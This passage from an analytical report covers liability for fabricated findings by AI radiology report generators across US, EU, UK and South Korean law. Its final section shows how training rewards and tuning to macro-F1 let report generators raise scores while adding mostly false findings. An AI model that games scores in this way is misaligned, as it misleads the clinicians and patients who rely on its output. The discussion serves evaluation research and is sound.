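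Nearly all image-reading AI has 510(k) clearance, so under *Lohr* federal law usually doesn't stop a patient from suing. Developers can make a narrower argument that federal law blocks some claims, because most of this software must also meet special controls written for its type. In *Papike v. Tambrands* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the FDA's detailed requirements for the wording of tampon warnings blocked a claim that the warning was inadequate. The radiology rules let the developer choose the wording of the label, so the argument looks weaker for image-reading AI.

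FDA clearance may not help the developer at trial either. In a 2016 case over pelvic mesh, *In re C. R. Bard*, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to keep evidence of 510(k) clearance from the jury because it had little to do with safety. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that patients can't sue on a claim that a developer deceived the FDA to get clearance.

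If the radiologist had been using the drafting software in a research study, the patient would not have given up her claim by signing the consent form, because FDA rules forbid consent forms that release a study's sponsor, investigator or institution from liability for negligence.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

The nearest precedent is the Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which concerned a missed disease and software that worked from measurements instead of images.

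Josh Sampson, 29, visited a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died months earlier of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know who else had it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, which offered up to 31 tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. Clinic staff measured Sampson's heart by ultrasound and sent the numbers to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into its software. The software marked each result normal or abnormal, and no doctor at HeartWise checked the report.

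The report put the patient's ultrasound measurements in the normal range. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, another congenital heart condition. One of the clinic's owners testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before the patient died.

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and the doctors, and the trial judge dismissed all the claims without a trial. On appeal, HeartWise cited its licence, under which the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court agreed that interpreting scans and making diagnoses were the doctors' job, and upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against HeartWise.

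The court had reasons for that result besides the licence, which is the only one Bettelheim (2026) gives in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. The widow had not alleged that HeartWise entered the data wrongly, used inaccurate criteria or designed the program negligently. Her own cardiologist testified that he was criticizing the clinic, not HeartWise, because the program suited people in their fifties. The court also held that her complaints concerned medical care, which falls under a malpractice statute that both sides agreed did not apply to HeartWise.

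However, the court revived the claim that HeartWise's website had misled Sampson about what the tests could find. The evidence that he relied on the website was mixed. His mother remembered the family looking at it together, but he had written on the clinic's form that he heard about the program from his sister, and Justice Cook would have dismissed the claim for that reason. The majority left it to a jury to decide whether he had relied on the website. It did not decide whether the advertising was false or had caused the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. The negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also remained, because those defendants had never asked the judge to dismiss them.

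Other states' courts don't have to follow the decision, and a developer of image-reading AI has reason to be wary of relying on it. The court accepted that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated accurate criteria as HeartWise's responsibility. A fabricated nodule is a mistake in the software's own output, made when the software interprets the image, a task HeartWise left to doctors. A patient who alleged such a mistake and had a supporting expert would avoid the main gaps in the widow's case. A licence clause like HeartWise's would still help the developer, and any company can write one. The fraud claim would be of little use to the woman in the biopsy case, who presumably never saw the developer's advertising.

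### Advertised hallucination rates

Regulators can act on misleading advertising even when no patient has been injured. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarized patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to tell customers about known risks, and either to explain how it defined and calculated any such rate it advertised or to have an independent auditor check it.

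The product summarized text, but companies that sell draft-report generators face the same problem. To show with 95% confidence that severe errors occur in no more than one in 100,000 outputs, a company would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find none. The definition of a hallucination matters just as much. An advertisement could accurately quote AIRead's 0.3% hallucination rate from Lim and colleagues' study and still mislead most buyers, because that figure excludes cases where the software reported disease in a clear lung.

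### When the hospital pays

A hospital is liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if it employs the radiologist, the patient can sue both. Many radiologists work for separate practices, but the patient may still be able to hold the hospital responsible if it presented the radiologist as its own staff. Patients can easily believe this because they never meet the radiologist.

The hospital can also be at fault itself. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients. It must keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, select competent doctors, oversee those who practise there, and enforce adequate rules for the quality of care. Three of these duties extend fairly easily to AI, though not every state recognizes all four.

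Software is equipment, so a hospital should find out how it performs before buying it. A hospital that never read the label would look careless, and one that relied on the label alone might too, since false-positive rates can vary between hospitals. Testing the software on its own past films would be a reasonable precaution for a large hospital, though a small one could argue that it lacked the staff.

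After installation, oversight means checking the accuracy of the AI's draft reports. If radiologists delete invented nodules every week but the hospital keeps no count, the patient could argue that a simple log would have revealed the problem before her biopsy. Her best evidence would be a log that the hospital kept but ignored.

The hospital's rules for using the software may matter most. A hospital that has the AI's draft report open before the image, or sets a pace that leaves doctors no time to compare the two, has helped cause the doctor's careless sign-off. Its position would be especially weak if the software's label told doctors to read the image first. The hospital might also have to answer for errors that affect some groups of patients more than others. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires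 "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms.

Suing the hospital as the seller of a defective product is usually less promising, because courts tend to see hospitals as providing a service. Alabama is more open to such claims. In *Mottern v. Baptist Health System, Inc* (Sellers, 2024), a patient had died after a contaminated injection. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) reports that the state's highest court allowed product liability and warranty claims against the hospital, but still required proof that it had breached the standard of care. The family therefore still had to prove most of what a malpractice case requires.

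### Who pays after the verdict

A verdict sets what each defendant owes the patient, but contracts and insurance can shift the cost to someone else. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. Suppose a jury awards the patient $100,000 and puts 50% of the blame on an independent radiologist, 20% on the hospital and 30% on the developer. The table shows who ends up paying under three contracts between the hospital and the developer.

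| | No indemnity | Hospital indemnifies developer | Developer indemnifies hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Hospital | $20,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Developer | $30,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

The patient receives the same amount in each case, provided everyone can pay, but the clause changes who has a reason to prevent the next error. Developers also commonly cap what they owe a customer, for example at a year's fees. The cap limits what the hospital can recover, but it doesn't bind the patient, who never signed the contract.

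Insurers pay some of these shares. Malpractice policies cover doctors' professional services, which presumably include a radiologist's review of a draft. Developers need cover for defective products or professional errors, and may find it harder to get. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If a small developer has no cover and little money, the patient may collect nothing from a verdict against it, and will pursue the hospital instead.

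### Developers that accept liability

Some makers of autonomous systems, which give a diagnosis without a doctor's review, accept liability for it. The best-known is Digital Diagnostics. In 2018 the FDA authorized its software, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina taken in ordinary clinics. The company has said it carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's performance. Since 2019, American Medical Association policy has been that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for misdiagnosis.

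This promise costs less than it might seem, at least for false findings. In the trial behind the authorization, the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would correctly flag about 87 patients and wrongly flag about 84. A wrongly flagged patient goes to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see regularly anyway. The software also checks for only one disease and has a known error rate, so an insurer can estimate the claims. Claims are much harder to estimate for a report generator that may describe any of hundreds of nonexistent findings, some leading to a biopsy.

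Anderson told Tanner that more technology companies may come to accept some liability. He gave the example of Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance. Renewing prescriptions is a different task from reading images, and a maker is less able to shift blame to a doctor the closer its product comes to making decisions alone.

### Chatbots with no doctor in between

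A developer loses several of its usual defences when someone shows its chatbot a photograph of a mole. No doctor is involved, so the learned intermediary rule shouldn't apply, and no radiologist has signed a report. The FDA hasn't approved the chatbot, so *Riegel* can't block the claim.

The developer would rely instead on its terms of use, which typically tell people not to treat answers as medical advice. Under the *Restatement*, a seller of a new product can't use contract terms to escape liability for physical injury, but that rule applies only if the chatbot is a product. A court might decide that its answer is more like the mushroom guide than the flight chart, and so not a product. The terms may also require private arbitration. The developer could also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post, but that argument is doubtful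 when the developer's own model wrote the answer.

A disclaimer seems least adequate when the chatbot describes an image it never received, as the models in Asadi and colleagues' study often did. The user doesn't know there is anything to doubt. Checking for a missing file is also an obvious safer design, and much easier to explain to a jury than a change in training.

The patient's main difficulty would be showing significant damages, because a dermatologist will probably check the mole and leave her with a small scar at worst. She would have a larger claim if she had acted on the AI's answer alone, for instance by burning off the mole with a corrosive paste, but the jury would probably find her partly to blame.

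### Laws passed and laws proposed

State legislatures have begun to settle some of these questions. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame one another. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients they are using it. The Texas law strengthens a claim against a radiologist who signed an AI draft without reading it, but it also gives the developer another argument that checking the draft was the doctor's job.

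Two US Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change developers' liability in opposite ways, but neither appears to have become law. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. The RISE Act would protect developers from suits over a professional's use of their AI if they published certain information about it. Utah is considering shared liability, according to Anderson.

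Doctors' groups want the law to place more of the cost on others. In its 2025 comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA said that worries about liability made physicians hesitate to adopt AI. In October 2026 it published a framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors don't control much of how companies build AI or how organizations use it, so in the association's view it shouldn't fall to them to protect patients from its errors. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can undo a court's division of blame (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

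The AMA went further in November when, according to Bettelheim, it called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability if an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants laws that make AI companies carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be liable for harmful errors. The Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution put to Kentucky's doctors in August, similarly calls for a law that would make health insurers and their software vendors share liability equally when the insurer's AI dictates what care is medically necessary.

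Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because they say buyers can't easily detect flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI and to avoid imposing monitoring duties that don't reflect a product's risk. Both groups have a point about what they can't control, but a hospital can compare the AI's drafts with signed reports, and only the developer can retrain the model.

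The AMA's case is strongest when a doctor can't check the AI's work, as in its example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. The radiologist in the biopsy case had the film and could have seen that the lung was clear. Signing the draft without looking at the film would probably not count as using the product as intended, so the proposed shield might not apply. If it did, the woman would have to recover from the hospital or the developer, which could be harder than recovering from the radiologist unless lawmakers also made those claims easier to prove.

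## Who pays in Europe, Britain and South Korea?

In the European Union (EU), a patient injured by a fabricated finding will soon have an easier claim against the developer than she would in much of the US. In England the health service usually pays, and a claim against the developer is harder. South Korea has approved two AI systems that draft reports, but it is less clear who would pay there for a fabricated finding.

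### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers, including software developers, pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were careful. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. A draft-report generator already in use could come under the new rules after a major update, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

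Each member state has to pass its own law by 9 December. Germany's law takes effect that day and covers apps, software and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on a German technology site. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would mostly have to rely on the old law, because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company.

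Under the directive, the woman in the biopsy case would have to prove that the software was defective, that she suffered an injury and that the defect caused it. The table compares her claim with one in the US.

| | US | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is online software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes |
| Test for a defective design | Often, whether a reasonable safer design existed | Whether it is as safe as the public is entitled to expect |
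| Access to the developer's evidence | Broad disclosure before trial | Disclosure once the claim is plausible |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | National standard, with presumptions for hard cases |
| Effect of the radiologist's carelessness | In some states, the developer pays less | The developer owes the patient just as much |

The directive excludes the content of digital files such as e-books, so the developer might argue that a drafted report is also information. US courts made a similar distinction when they treated a flight chart as a product but not a mushroom guide. The argument looks weaker in Europe because the directive expressly covers damage that software causes "through its execution", and the sentence about the nodule didn't exist until the software ran.

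The patient doesn't have to name a safer design to show a defect. The court asks what safety the public is entitled to expect. That test is vague for software known to make mistakes, though a nodule reported on a clear film would be hard to excuse. A warning can't make an unsafe product safe. The court also has to consider foreseeable misuse, including mistakes by inattentive users, so a developer should expect some radiologists to sign reports too quickly.

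The rules on evidence are a bigger change for European patients than they would be for American ones, who can already demand documents from the other side. The court must presume that the software was defective if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the patient shows that an "obvious malfunction" injured her during foreseeable use. The directive's example of such a malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, and her lawyer would compare the invented nodule to that.

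Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes a claim excessively difficult to prove. The patient then only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works, and the developer can try to rebut the presumption. According to the directive, national courts often require a high degree of probability. "Likely" is a meaningfully lower standard there, but it may differ little from the usual American one.

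The patient still has problems with evidence. If the film is clear, she may not need help to prove the defect, but she does need to show that the nodule came from the software. The hospital probably has the film and may have the draft. If she sues only the developer, national rules, rather than the directive, determine what the hospital has to hand over. Causation could also be difficult to prove. A court can presume it when an injury is typical of the defect, but no earlier cases show that a collapsed lung is a typical result of an invented nodule.

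The largest difference from US law arises when the radiologist was also careless. In the earlier example, the award is $100,000 and the developer bears 30% of the blame. The patient could collect only $30,000 from the developer in some US states, but the full $100,000 under the directive. The developer could then try to recover part of that from the radiologist or the hospital under national law. A contract between the hospital and the developer can't reduce what the patient receives.

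As in the US, a patient whose CT scan shows a clear lung would usually recover nothing from the developer. The directive covers only medically recognised psychological harm, which doesn't include a week of worry, and the cost of an unnecessary scan doesn't by itself support a claim.

A developer can avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence is weak against claims over fabricated findings, which researchers have documented for years, and member states can remove it for some products. If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or authorised representative instead. She can also sue the company that supplied a defective foundation model, unless the fault lay in the device maker's design or instructions. If the model was free, open-source software that nobody supplied commercially, only the device maker is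 liable for it. A hospital that builds a draft-report generator for its own use also appears to count as a manufacturer.

### Device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into risk classes by intended use. Software that supplies information for a diagnosis generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organization that a national authority appoints. For a device in class III, the highest, approval includes a review of the clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* by Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, an AI system for skin lesions.

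Image-reading software that needs a notified body's approval is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers to state the system's accuracy, build in automatic logging and design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, though training alone may not prevent automation bias.

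The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. Those products include medical devices, so the later date should apply to image-reading AI.

The duties matter for compensation because a court must presume a defect if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury she suffered. One of the directive's examples is software that lacks a required logging function. Until August 2028, a patient will have to rely mainly on breaches of the device rules.

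The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against doctors and hospitals therefore still depend largely on national law. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (Comité de Bioética de España, 2026), a joint opinion by the Spanish, Portuguese and Italian ethics councils, covers each country's liability system separately.

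### Britain: the health service usually pays

An English doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. Lawyers call this the Bolam test, and a later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis. A radiologist who looked at the film and deferred to the AI's draft would need experts to say that responsible colleagues work that way and that the practice makes sense.

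In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on harm from AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the group, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out, but courts will probably take it seriously.

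The law firm Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A clinician who doesn't understand an AI tool, or doesn't supervise its output, could be found negligent. A radiologist who refuses to use a tool that is good at finding tumours might also be found negligent. The firm also describes a harder case, in which a clinician reasonably relies on an AI that turns out to be wrong. The clinician can argue that there was no breach of duty, and the patient may have to pursue the developer.

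Hospital trusts in the National Health Service (NHS) are less able to shift liability to others because they owe patients a non-delegable duty of care. A trust remains responsible for careful treatment even when it gives the work to someone else, so Clyde & Co conclude that it is unlikely to escape liability by saying that the AI was defective. But the duty is still one of reasonable care, and courts have not yet decided whether a trust that chose its software well and trained its staff must pay for an error that nobody could reasonably have caught.

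If the claim succeeds, the money usually comes from an NHS scheme. The trust remains the legal defendant, but NHS Resolution, which runs the schemes, handles the claim. Its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that the schemes cover negligence claims over care that uses AI, including in research and pilot projects. They still apply if an employee uses AI in a way the trust hasn't approved, as long as the work is for NHS patients and part of the employee's job. A radiologist employed by the NHS therefore faces less financial risk than an American radiologist in private practice, though a claim can still damage their career.

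NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS far more often than developers. It advises trusts to make developers carry enough insurance and to include a clear right of recovery in their contracts. It also wants trusts to record which version of a tool was in use and why clinicians followed or overrode it, and these records would help patients too.

### Suing a British developer

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co think it might cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not a chatbot. If so, when AI reports a nodule that isn't there, whether the Act applies could depend on whether the software came inside the machine or over the internet. Mondaq's *Doctors bots and the buck* goes further, stating that courts have held that software is not a product under the Act.

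The Law Commission's *Product liability* describes a plan to close this gap. In October 2026 the commission, which advises on law reform, proposed that software and AI should count as products however suppliers deliver them. It also proposed that courts should presume a defect unless the defendant disproves it, in cases where proof is exceptionally difficult. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to act, so the gap will probably last for some time.

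Companies that make general-purpose models have another possible defence. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that these companies will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Much will depend on what counts as unforeseeable, and harm from an invented melanoma would be hard to describe that way.

Doctors want developers to bear more of the cost. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warned in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) that clinicians could end up with all the legal responsibility for an AI's mistake. In its example, a family doctor follows an AI's unsafe advice on warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient then has a haemorrhage. Medical Protection wants a law modelled on the EU directive, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. It would save money if developers paid more, but its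 example shows a real gap, since a negligence claim against the doctor does not correct the software.

The government's advisers also want clearer rules. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare called uncertainty over liability a significant obstacle to adoption, according to *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In September 2026 the commission recommended that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's duties. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that it also asked the health department to bring organizations together to ensure that patients can get redress, a recommendation that doesn't settle who would pay.

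### When DERM decides without a dermatologist

DERM analyses close-up photographs of skin lesions and can clear a patient without a doctor's review. In May 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, conditionally recommended it for three years while the company behind it, Skin Analytics, collects more evidence. The company's *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes DERM as authorised to make decisions about skin cancer "without oversight".

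In practice, the NHS lets DERM act alone only when it classes a lesion as benign. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, the patient can then leave the urgent cancer pathway, with advice to keep watching the lesion. If DERM reports cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. NHS England also recommends a second reader for patients with black or brown skin, and suggests one for everyone when a hospital first introduces the system.

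Under this arrangement, a doctor can catch a fabricated melanoma before it affects the patient, so the main unsupervised risk is a missed cancer. NHS England estimates that DERM could discharge about 30% of urgent referrals, and only about 6% of all urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. Of 1,000 patients, roughly 700 would still go to a dermatologist, and about 640 of them would not have cancer. Not all 640 would be false alarms, because some patients have pre-cancers or lesions that DERM can't assess.

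According to Skin Analytics, an independent evaluation that the NHS commissioned found that 99.8% of DERM's all-clears for melanoma were correct, compared with 98.9% of dermatologists'. That is about 2 missed melanomas per 1,000 all-clears for DERM and 11 for dermatologists.

No NHS guidance on DERM appears to settle who pays when it wrongly clears a patient. In Bevan Brittan's *Fully autonomous AI clinical decision making* (2025), the lawyer Dan Morris argues that it would be unfair to blame individual clinicians for a decision they had no part in. He expects disputes to be between patients and the healthcare providers and developers. The NHS trust is a more likely defendant than Skin Analytics, because the trust has a non-delegable duty and it is uncertain whether the 1987 Act covers software. The trust could then try to recover the money from Skin Analytics under their contract.

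Who pays might change if a doctor working for the company does the second reading. Skin Analytics' *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) describes an option in which a dermatologist contracted by the company checks low-risk lesions. If that dermatologist carelessly agrees with a wrong all-clear, the patient may have a negligence claim that doesn't depend on whether DERM is a product.

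### South Korea's approvals

South Korea has approved AI products that draft chest X-ray reports, a kind of product the FDA has not allowed. By 8 April 2026 its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety had approved Soombit.ai's AIRead-CXR, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*. It was the first generative AI medical device approved in the country. Deepnoid's M4CXR followed in June, according to Kim (2026) in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*. Both are class III devices, the second-highest of South Korea's four risk classes.

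The ministry had authorised clinical trials of both products, Soombit.ai's in April 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*) and Deepnoid's in August. It isn't clear what rate of fabricated findings the ministry would accept, or whether it attached any condition about them to the approvals. This matters because, in Lim and colleagues' study, AIRead often reported lung opacities that CT scans didn't show.

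South Korean specialists support only a narrow use of such software. For *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, a 2025 position statement by the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology, 20 chest radiologists tried AIRead-CXR and a rival product on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals. Of the six settings they considered, including emergency rooms and intensive care, they agreed that the software was reliable and appropriate only for health screening, and only if a radiologist validated each report, as jryoungw explains in the blog post *AI 기반 판독문 생성*. Deepnoid, by contrast, promotes M4CXR for rapid preliminary results in emergencies, according to Asia Economy's *Deepnoid Receives MFDS Approval for Clinical Trial Plan of Generative AI 'M4CXR'*.

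Few patients in screening are ill, so missed findings may be the smallest risk there, but most of the nodules that a draft reports could be false. If a radiologist signed a draft containing a false nodule, the society's insistence on validation would help the patient argue that the radiologist had been careless. A claim against Soombit.ai would be less certain, because South Korea's Product Liability Act covers manufactured or processed movable goods, and the patient would first have to persuade a court that software counts as such goods.

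## What do these rules reward developers for building?

The developer sets the confidence threshold above which its software reports a nodule, long before anyone sues over an invented one. Tests, labels and liability all give it reasons to raise or lower that threshold, so each rule favours some models over others. No study appears to have measured how a change in the law alters the software that developers ship. Any link from a legal rule to a model's behaviour is therefore an inference, though each has some evidence for and against it.

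### When is a doubtful finding worth reporting?

Suppose that software puts the probability of a nodule at p. Reporting the nodule costs C_false if it isn't there, and staying silent costs C_miss if it is. The expected cost of reporting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of silence is p × C_miss. Reporting is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a finding is 9 times as bad as reporting a false one, the software should report any finding that is more than 10% likely to be real. If liability makes a miss 49 times as bad, the threshold falls to 2%.

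If 1,000 films each show a faint shadow with a 5% chance of being a nodule, software using the 10% threshold reports none of them and misses 50 nodules. At the 2% threshold, it reports them all, finding the 50 nodules but adding 950 false findings. The 2% threshold is better if a missed nodule does patients 49 times as much harm as a false finding, because missing 50 nodules would then do as much harm as 2,450 false findings. If the true ratio is 9, missing them would do only as much harm as 450 false findings, so lowering the threshold for fear of lawsuits has roughly doubled the harm.

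Detection software lets a developer set such a threshold directly. A report generator has no single threshold because it chooses words rather than findings. Its balance between false and missed findings depends on the training reports, the scores that developers use as rewards, and decoding, the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into a finished text. Some invented findings have little to do with this balance, such as the hysterectomies that a CT generator wrote into the reports of patients with a prostate.

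### What each rule favours

If approval depends mainly on finding disease, developers have reason to make their software report more. According to Palmer, developers validate most radiology AI on whether it detects a single finding with high sensitivity. VisiRad XR met the goal of its study even though radiologists reported more false nodules with it. But the study's main measure, the area under the curve, doesn't improve just because software reports more, and Qure.ai won clearance with far fewer false marks. The FDA's tests seem to allow over-reporting more than they encourage it. The figures companies choose to announce, such as Harrison.ai's count of missed abnormalities that its drafts included, may encourage it more.

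A label that leaves every decision to the doctor gives developers less reason to produce drafts that need little checking, because the radiologist spends the time and may take the blame. The Alabama court accepted much the same division of work in the HeartWise case. But the label excuses missed findings as well as false ones, so it doesn't clearly favour software that invents findings. Developers also have a commercial reason to make checking quick, for instance by highlighting every abnormal statement, as the software in Acosta and colleagues' trial did.

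Fear of missed-diagnosis suits should favour long, hedged reports, but the lengths of actual drafts don't fit this very well. Patients sue more often over missed findings than false ones, and mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct alarm. A radiologist might well prefer, then, software that mentions every doubtful shadow as "possible". The extra length is a drawback, since longer answers contained more errors in Wang and Li's study. If lawsuits drove length, a commercial hospital product should write longer reports than a general model. In Lim and colleagues' comparison, however, the commercial product AIRead wrote the shortest AI reports, and MedGemma, a general medical model that Google releases for other developers to build on, wrote the longest.

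Radiologists' reports are also less exhaustive than the fear of lawsuits would suggest. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-read chest X-rays from a public collection. Among cases where at least one of the two saw the finding, the original reports omitted an enlarged heart in 14 of 32, a partial collapse of lung tissue in 21 of 55, and fluid around the lung in 16 of 142. Some of these findings were probably debatable, because a finding counted even if only one reader saw it. Others were mild and unrelated to the reason for the X-ray, such as a slightly large heart on a film ordered to check the position of a tube.

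Weak liability may give developers little financial incentive to reduce false findings. Suppose a false finding causes a $100,000 injury, one such injury in 100 leads to a successful claim, and the developer bears 30% of the award. Its expected bill is $300 per injury. Under the EU directive, which lets the patient collect the whole award from the developer, the figure would be $1,000 before the developer recovers anything from other liable parties. False findings that cause only worry and an extra scan would cost the developer nothing in either case. The 1% is invented, but with no established case of an injured patient, the real share can't be large. Developers with weak liability also pay little for missed findings, so the balance between the two errors depends on testing, sales and training scores instead. Exceptions include the makers of autonomous systems who accept liability, and the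 Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies over its advertised hallucination rate.

Radiologists probably push hardest in the other direction, because they stop using tools that raise too many alarms. In Acosta and colleagues' trial, drafts cut the median time for a CT report by 138 seconds. If a radiologist needed a minute to check and delete each false finding, slightly more than two per report would cancel the saving. Some of the CT generators in *RadMatch* added more false findings than that.

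But this pressure applies only to the false findings that radiologists notice, so a hospital that chooses software by how much time it saves could end up rewarding errors that are hard to spot.

### How scores set the threshold

Developers train models on scores because lawsuits are too rare and arrive years too late to train on. After a model has learned to imitate radiologists' reports, many developers continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports for the same image, a program scores each one, usually against the radiologist's report, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most use a method in which a report's reward depends on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If every report in the group contains the same false nodule, training doesn't discourage it.

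Many of the scores are versions of F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (2026) uses F1 over 14 labels as part of its reward to reduce invented findings, but F1 gives a false finding the same weight as a missed one. F1 is twice the number of correct findings, divided by the number of findings reported plus the number really present. Reporting one more finding that has probability p of being correct adds an expected 2p to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score only if p is more than half the current F1. This threshold is lower for worse systems, so they gain by reporting more doubtful findings. A system with an F1 of 0.4 gains by reporting anything more than 20% likely, and one with an F1 of 0.2 gains by reporting anything more than 10% likely.

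In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 13 versions of report generators write 32 reports for each chest X-ray, estimated the probability of each of 14 labels, and tuned the final decision to different scores. One score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 for each label, which counts a rare disease as much as a common one. If a model almost never gets a rare disease right, its F1 for that disease is near zero, and so is the probability threshold for reporting it.

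On IU-Xray, one of the two collections, a rule tuned towards macro-F1 marked an average of 1.13 labels per film when it had to choose a combination that appeared in an existing report. When it could decide each label freely, it marked 9.82 of the 14. Only 3.1% to 8.8% of the added labels were right, depending on the model. Macro-F1 still rose by an average of 0.044, while micro-F1, which pools all the labels before computing the score, fell by 0.221. A developer who looked only at macro-F1 would have called this an improvement. The effect was much smaller on the other collection, MIMIC-CXR, where the average rose from 2.03 labels to 2.65.

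Zhao and colleagues then asked a model to write reports that contained the chosen labels. On IU-Xray, the reports kept about 35% of the labels from the free macro-F1 rule. On MIMIC-CXR, the writing step removed 488 false labels but also 215 correct ones. Even a developer who sets a sensible threshold for each disease can't assume that the finished reports will match the labels those thresholds select.

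Idoko and colleagues' experiment also produced a higher score alongside more invention. When the model could retrieve other patients' reports, its F1 doubled even though it invented far more findings, and its omission rate fell only from 80% to 74%.

Newer scores use a language model to compare the two reports. One of the best known, GREEN, instructs the model to count clinically significant and insignificant errors of six types, according to the prompt reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026). False findings and missing findings are two of the six, and nothing in the instructions makes one worse than the other. GREEN agrees with human graders better than several older scores do, but *EditGRPO* (2025) rejected it as a reward because running a language model for every score is slow and expensive. Developers can therefore end up training a model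 on a cruder score than the one researchers would trust to evaluate it.

### A score weighted by harm

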